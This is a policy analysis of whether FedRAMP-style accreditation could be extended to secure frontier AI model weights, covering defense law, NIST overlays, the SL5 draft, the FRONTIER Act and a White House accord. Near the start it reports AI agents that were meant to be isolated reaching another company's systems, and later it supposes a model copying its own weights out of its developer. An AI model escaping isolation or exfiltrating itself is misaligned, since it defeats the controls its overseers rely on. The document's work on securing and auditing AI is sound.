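The certification didn't cover the model's behavior. The test systems where the attack began were probably outside the assessed scope too, unless they used agency data or could affect the government service. Adding the new models was most likely an adaptive change, which requires notice but no new assessment. OpenAI would have had to report the attack to FedRAMP as an incident only if it was likely to affect agency data.

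Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents entered the accredited product or took agency data, so the attack shouldn't be called a failure of that product. But an agency official who saw that the product was FedRAMP-authorized might have assumed that someone in government had considered the attack before approving the models, which the certification process didn't require. The official would have had to ask OpenAI what had changed since the test before deciding whether to attach conditions to the agency's ATO.

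The incident is also some evidence about weight security, though not about the government service. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but they reached another company's systems. If the same network held weights, a thief might have found a way to send them out. However, an agent doesn't need the weights on its own machine, because it can send requests to a model running elsewhere. An outsider would need to know how OpenAI had separated the agents from the weights before concluding that the weights were exposed.

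### The attacks that didn't succeed

News reports and official reviews mostly describe successful attacks. If phishing-resistant login stops a thousand attempts to take over engineers' accounts, those attempts will probably be recorded only in logs that journalists don't see. The Microsoft and BeyondTrust cases became public because the attackers got in, so we can't use them to estimate what share of attacks the controls stopped.

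The attackers were also unusually capable. Researchers have followed Storm-0558 for more than 20 years and linked it to thefts from Google and the security company RSA. NIST advises that its baselines need additional controls against such attackers. A failure against a group this capable is weak evidence that the controls would fail against an ordinary criminal.

Federal accreditation also has useful requirements. Companies must list their machines, keep logs, look for flaws and repair them. A company making its first complete inventory may discover an old server that still holds a copy of its weights. FedRAMP can also push for faster repairs. After the Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP's director told vendors that were slow to patch to stay out of government, according to a July 2026 Nextgov headline.

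Dan Medina of the security company Glasswall Solutions called NIST standards a "really great step" but not the end of the process, and added that anyone still relying on the checklists should be well past that stage (Lynch, 2018). His description of the standards as a great step fits a young AI company better than an established one. A first certification might make a startup introduce access reviews and central logs that it had put off. A large developer may already have both, so certification would change much less there.

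The 2023 intrusion provides some support for this view. The State Department detected Storm-0558 because it had detailed logs and people who knew how to use them. Once Microsoft blocked the stolen key, the group almost immediately turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, an attack that the login controls in federal baselines are designed to stop. The Cyber Safety Review Board also recommended strengthening FedRAMP through stricter logging rules, periodic reviews of older authorizations, and special reviews by government experts in especially serious cases.

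These benefits are plausible, but nobody can measure them from attacks that left no public trace. Not every improvement at an accredited company would be due to accreditation either, since companies that already take security seriously may be more likely to apply.

Controlled attacks would provide better evidence than waiting for real breaches. FedRAMP already requires red team exercises for Classes C and D. It could have the same team attack a sample of services before certification and again a year later, with the same time, tools and starting access, and compare the results with those for similar services that hadn't applied. If the team reached protected data in 12 of 20 services before certification and in 5 of them afterwards, while its success rate against the comparison group stayed at about 60%, that would be fairly strong evidence that certification helped. To test the protection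 of model weights, the team would have to try to copy a model-sized file, starting from a researcher's laptop as well as from inside the government service.

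## Proposals to extend federal accreditation to frontier model weights

Congress has ordered the Defense Department to extend its contract security rules to model weights, and a House bill would put frontier developers under federal oversight. NIST, the Defense Department and several private groups are adapting SP 800-53 to AI. Much of this work starts from systems that the government buys or uses, so it may not cover some copies of a developer's weights.

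### The defense law's AI security framework

In December 2025, Congress used the yearly defense policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), to direct the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI that the department acquires. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) defines the technology to protect as an acquired system and the components involved in developing and deploying it, including model weights.

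The framework has to address theft, tampering, insiders and supply chains. Its requirements must be proportional to the risk to national security or foreign policy if someone stole or altered the technology. This test suits weights better than FIPS 199, which has an agency rate the harm from losing its own information, because a leading model could need strict protection even if the department used it only to summarize public documents.

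Congress told the department to draw on NIST's 800 series "to the maximum extent feasible" and to implement the framework as an extension of existing defense schemes, including CMMC. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) reads the law as directing the department to add the framework to both CMMC and its contracting rules. The strictest requirements must protect the most capable systems at a level similar to national security systems, well above what CMMC now requires of most contractors.

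The law does not specify which copies of the weights it covers. If a developer sells the department its ordinary commercial model, the copies on its training cluster and in its checkpoint store are arguably components involved in development. On a narrower reading, the department acquired only the copy used to serve it, and the research copies belong to a different system. The department could settle this when it writes the framework.

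The framework also binds only companies with a defense contract "or other agreement" to develop, deploy, store or host the AI. That wording seems broad enough to cover the prototype agreements that can fall outside CMMC. But if the department uses Claude through Bedrock, AWS may be the only company with an agreement, in which case the framework would not bind Anthropic. And if the department stops buying from a developer because its security is poor, the framework no longer covers that developer's weights.

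Congress set no deadline for the framework itself, but the secretary owed Congress a progress update within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. Section 1513 puts no direct duty on developers until the department changes its contracting rules or takes similar action. When it does, the department must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Section 1512 concerns AI used inside the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

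### Overlays and guidance

NIST is writing SP 800-53 overlays for AI. It renamed the project in October 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists model weights among the components the overlays will address. Four of the five planned overlays are for organizations that use or adapt AI, and the fifth is for developers. For the developer overlay, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) proposes matching SP 800-53 controls to existing guidance on secure development and on preventing misuse of powerful models.

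NIST's work on the overlays has been slow. It hoped to publish the first public draft in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications, and by late October its project website listed no later draft. NIST says the overlays are voluntary, so the developer overlay would not be binding unless FedRAMP or an agency adopted it.

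The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) matches attacks at each stage of an AI system's life to controls that could reduce them. It warns that poor security could let unauthorized people view a model, and it tells security teams to check which safeguards a model inherits from the machines it runs on. But the guide covers only systems operated by or for the department, and officials choose which of its recommendations to apply. They still base the level of protection on the system's mission and the information it handles.

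The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, in a passage about military and intelligence use. Such standards could address buildings and chips that FedRAMP assessors rarely see at AI companies, but they would cover commercial training clusters only if the government applied them there. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan and describes agencies' response as a "litany" of requests for information, evaluations, new standards and other measures. An executive order Trump signed in June 2026 aims, among other things, to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

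The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further than any of these. It would keep the weights of the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a network that has no outside connections. It would physically limit how fast data could leave an enclave, and anything too large would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Only tested and signed software could run inside. The draft also includes dual authorization and an insider threat program, both of which FedRAMP leaves out of its lists.

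The complete SP 800-53 overlay will build on IL6, which incorporates FedRAMP High, so Thiergart and colleagues treat federal accreditation as a lower layer of weight security. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI labs. The draft's acknowledgments include security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic, with a note that this doesn't imply their endorsement.

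Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to develop the missing hardware, software, personnel and facility security. An accreditation scheme can only identify these gaps, since an assessor can't certify a chip feature that no manufacturer sells.

### A federal bill and the state and European rules

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the closest thing to a FedRAMP for AI developers, though it isn't based on FedRAMP. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required developers to publish their security procedures and undergo audits by independent verification organizations under the Commerce Department's oversight, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

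The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license those organizations and receive incident reports. The new official would have 180 days to write several sets of rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The Under Secretary might be able to use those requirements to make an SP 800-53 overlay mandatory. Large developers would need an annual audit and would have to publish a redacted report, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a third-party summary.

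The verifiers' main task would differ from a FedRAMP assessor's. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, says verifiers would judge whether a developer adequately mitigates catastrophic risk, and could compete to develop better methods. Weight security would be one part of this judgment. A developer with strong safeguards against misuse but mediocre protection against spies could conceivably pass, unless the rules set a separate minimum for security.

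Developers might also use accreditation as evidence that they meet state and European rules. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards and how they secure unreleased weights. A developer could cite SP 800-53 in that description, but the law doesn't treat a FedRAMP certification as proof of compliance. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to specify the attackers their security should withstand, but no FedRAMP class specifies these. Illinois' SB 315 requires safety audits, and California has new laws on validating AI auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) mentions both states' audit rules but no exemption for companies with a federal accreditation.

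| Step | Whom it binds | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under defense agreements | Not settled; possibly CMMC assessors | Law since December 18, 2025 |
| NIST overlays | Nobody | Nobody, unless an agency adopts them | Outline for predictive AI, January 2026 |
| Defense tailoring guide | Nobody; it advises on defense AI systems | Officials who authorize each system | Version 2, July 2025 |
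| High-security data center standards | Nobody yet | Not settled | Recommended in July 2025 |
| SL5 draft | Developers that choose to adopt it | The developer's own security officer, for facilities | Version 0.1, March 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with yearly audits for large ones | Licensed verifiers | In House committees since July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) |

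### Making weights the protected asset

A certification for weights would start from the consequences of a model's theft, as Congress did in section 1513. Those consequences could change whenever the developer trained a more capable model, even if the machines and staff stayed the same.

Extending accreditation to model weights would require deciding which models are valuable enough to cover. The SL5 draft leaves this to the developer, which makes sense for a voluntary standard. In a mandatory scheme, a developer could avoid expensive controls by setting the threshold just above its newest model. The government could instead set the threshold through capability tests, but until reliable tests exist, covering each developer's most capable model by default might be simpler. The rule would also have to cover compressed and fine-tuned versions, because a thief would gain nearly as much from a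 4-bit copy as from the original.

The assessment could then cover every resource that holds the weights or can give someone access to them, instead of using FedRAMP's test about federal customer data. This would include the training cluster, checkpoint store, commercial servers and any researcher's machine with a copy, as well as the login systems and build pipelines that control access to them. A cloud host's copy would also be in scope, although the developer could rely on the host's assessment for physical security.

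In the earlier four-site example, making only the government environment perfectly secure cut the total risk from 10.1% to 9.7%. A scheme that covered all four sites and halved the risk at each would cut the total from 10.1% to about 5.2%.

A wider scope would also change how a developer can save money. Instead of separating its government service, it could delete copies of the weights it doesn't need and give fewer machines access to the rest, which would make theft harder.

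### Choosing the attacker and the extra controls

Each class should be defined by the attacker it is meant to withstand. The scheme could use RAND's levels, with one class for criminal groups and insiders, another for ordinary state operations, and a third for a top-priority campaign by a leading state. Assessors could then give a red team the time, budget and starting access that suit the class.

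Red-team testing would work less well for the highest class, because no red team can imitate 1,000 people working for years with state resources. Assessors would have to rely more on reviewing the design, for example by checking whether a physical limit would still hold if the attacker controlled every computer inside the enclave.

The High baseline would remain the starting point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by a US think tank, recommends building an overlay on it. The analysis identifies several problems that are specific to clusters for training frontier models:

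- Most data moves between machines inside the cluster, so firewalls at its edge see little of the traffic.
- The system that manages the machines can reach many of them at once, so one intrusion there can spread across the cluster.
- Checkpoints let engineers resume an interrupted training run, but each one is also a portable copy of the model.
- Ordinary monitoring tools may not be able to keep up with the volume of data.

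An SP 800-53 overlay for model weights could treat checkpoint stores and management networks as highly sensitive. It could also require a hardware limit on outgoing data, alerts for access to weight files, and a yearly test in which testers try to steal a model-sized file.

Dual authorization would help much more if the developer also cut the number of people who can approve access. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 1% chance of recruiting each person with access, independently of the others, and any two of them could approve a theft together.

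| People with access | Chance of recruiting at least one | Chance of recruiting at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 300 | 95% | 80% |

Requiring a second approval cuts the risk by about 90% if 20 people have access, but if 300 do, an intelligence service would probably still find two to recruit. These figures are invented, and a real service would choose its targets carefully, but an overlay that required dual authorization without limiting access could leave much of the risk in place.

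### Who decides, and what counts as theft

An agency's authorizing official can't accept the risk that stolen weights might harm the public, so a weight certification would need another official who answers for that harm. In the SL5 draft, the developer's chief security officer or site security manager accredits its facilities, so the company approves its own security. A defense official would be more independent but have authority only over contractors. The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act seems the best of the three, because the office could make rules for frontier developers whether or not they sell to the government.

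The official's refusal would also need a consequence. When an agency denies an ATO, it doesn't use the service. But if an official refuses to certify a model's storage, the weights still exist, and cancelling a contract doesn't make them safer. The decision would be more useful if made before the developer trains the model or sends it to a new site. For weights that already exist, the official might order the developer to remove access, delete copies or move them offline by a certain date. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to have more tools for making companies close gaps early.

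The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) already contains a usable definition of theft. The bill counts accessing, modifying or exfiltrating a frontier model's weights without authorization as a critical safety incident. The developer wouldn't have to show that anyone used the stolen model or that the theft affected a customer. Stealing a copy from a research cluster would therefore count, although FedRAMP wouldn't require the developer to report it.

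A reporting scheme should probably also cover strongly suspected theft, since a developer may find an unexplained transfer of a terabyte without being able to prove what was in it. Reports would have to stay confidential at first to avoid helping other attackers. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, an early version of part of next year's defense bill, lists a Defense Department program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. That program might give contractors a way to report, but it couldn't replace a duty that covers every frontier developer.

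Much of the existing machinery could carry over:

| Existing part | What could stay | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | Control texts and the overlay method | Provider-set values would have to cover weights |
| Inheritance | The host's evidence about guards, locks and networks | The host would also have to show how it protects stored weights |
| Independent assessors | Recognition, yearly reviews and limits on consulting | Specialist skills, and preferably assignment by the government |
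| 20x tests | Frequent checks and a record of failures | Tests would start from an inventory of every copy |
| Change notices | The duty to assess and record changes | Notice before a new site or company receives weights |
| Incident reports | Short deadlines and later updates | Theft would count even if no agency data was at risk |

### The case for reusing the federal machinery

The main advantage of extending accreditation to model weights is that SP 800-53 already contains many of the controls that a weight scheme would add to FedRAMP's lists. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the common standards weren't designed for AI training, but that many of their controls remain "foundational". An overlay would let a developer keep its existing procedures for logins, logs and repairs while it worked on the unfamiliar controls.

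The assessors are a weaker reason to extend federal accreditation to model weights, because they have conflicts of interest and aren't required to understand AI systems. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the audit industry remains independent, according to the forum essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. Those reports could expose a pattern of lenient audits, but they wouldn't remove the assessors' incentive to be lenient.

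Enforcement under existing law is a better argument. If the Defense Department puts weight security in a contract, it can refuse to pay a contractor that doesn't comply, and the Justice Department can pursue one that lied about complying. A voluntary standard has no comparable penalty. *AI supply chain and security*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, describes a steady series of settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without making the effort to meet them. The firm expects something similar for AI.

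### The case against it, and possible replies

A developer could respond to a federal accreditation scheme for model weights by producing more documents without improving its security. Automated tests and attempted thefts by a red team would help prevent this, provided that the developer didn't choose all the targets. Otherwise, the red team might attack a well-guarded server and miss a second copy of the weights on a laptop.

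The burden of stricter security is harder to judge. The SL5 draft would forbid interactive coding inside weight enclaves and might make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites. Researchers would lose time, and the developer might fall behind a rival with looser rules. If extra security cost $20 million a year and lowered the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 5%, it would pay for itself when a theft would do more than $400 million of damage. A developer that would lose only $300 million itself might not spend the money, even if a theft would do several billion dollars of damage to everyone else. That difference is a reason for a public requirement, but it doesn't justify SL5 controls for every model.

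Slow standards could also be a problem. By the time NIST finishes an overlay, developers may have changed how they train models. An accreditation scheme for weights could specify outcomes for software, as FedRAMP 20x does, and set firm rules for a few measures that stay relevant, such as limits on outgoing data and on the number of people with access.

The shortage of assessors may be more manageable than it appears, because few companies train frontier models. Suppose ten companies each need a yearly review that takes ten times the 480 hours FedRAMP first spent on GCC High. The work would take 48,000 hours a year, or about 27 full-time reviewers. That is slightly more than FedRAMP's whole staff in March 2026, but small for a federal program. Recruiting 27 people who understand both AI clusters and state espionage would be much harder than funding their salaries.

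The assessment methods are also unfinished. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes third-party audits and a procurement gate, apparently a condition for selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) responds that the main requirements rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". This objection applies more to judging a model's dangerous capabilities than to checking how its weights are stored. An assessor can already count how many accounts can read a file or measure how fast data leaves a machine, so an accreditation scheme could begin with those checks.

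The most difficult objection is that even a good scheme might fail against a leading state. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. They also find that current AI chips lack some protections that SL5 requires, and that commercial chip designs don't account for physical attacks. An official who certified a developer at SL5 today would give false assurance.

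The government could deal with this by leaving the top class empty until a developer can meet its requirements. Developers could still earn the lower classes, and buyers would see that nobody had qualified for the highest one. The government would face pressure to relax the requirements, especially if agencies already depended on the models, as happened with GCC High. The official would need the authority to keep the class empty for years.

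### The White House accord's outside audits

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a voluntary alternative on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised to use an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A committee of independent directors would receive the results and make sure the company fixed any problems.

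The accord has an advantage over FedRAMP for this purpose because it concerns a company's models during both training and deployment, so an auditor could examine systems that no agency uses. The auditor would also report to directors responsible for the whole company, rather than to an official responsible for one agency's data.

The commitments are mainly about what models can do and how they behave. The companies agreed to monitor risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop their models from hacking other systems. The commitments don't mention theft of the weights. The controls would presumably count as having failed if a model copied its own weights out of the company, but might not if a foreign agent copied them. An auditor could therefore give a developer a favorable report without asking how many people can read the model files.

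Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also has no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could both truthfully report passing an audit even if one faced much harder tests. FedRAMP at least has published requirements and a public list of assessors. The accord's quoted terms don't require companies to publish the audits or report thefts to the government, and they set no penalty for withdrawing.

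The signatories say it may make sense to put these steps into law as the technology develops. OpenAI has gone further, with a top executive endorsing mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The companies have also promised to meet regularly to set standards. They could agree that every audit will cover all copies of the weights, use the same overlay and include an attempted theft. Crowell & Moring warns that such cooperation may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A shared rule about securing weights should be easier to defend than an agreement about when to release models. A single developer could also avoid the antitrust concerns by writing those terms into its own contract with its auditor.
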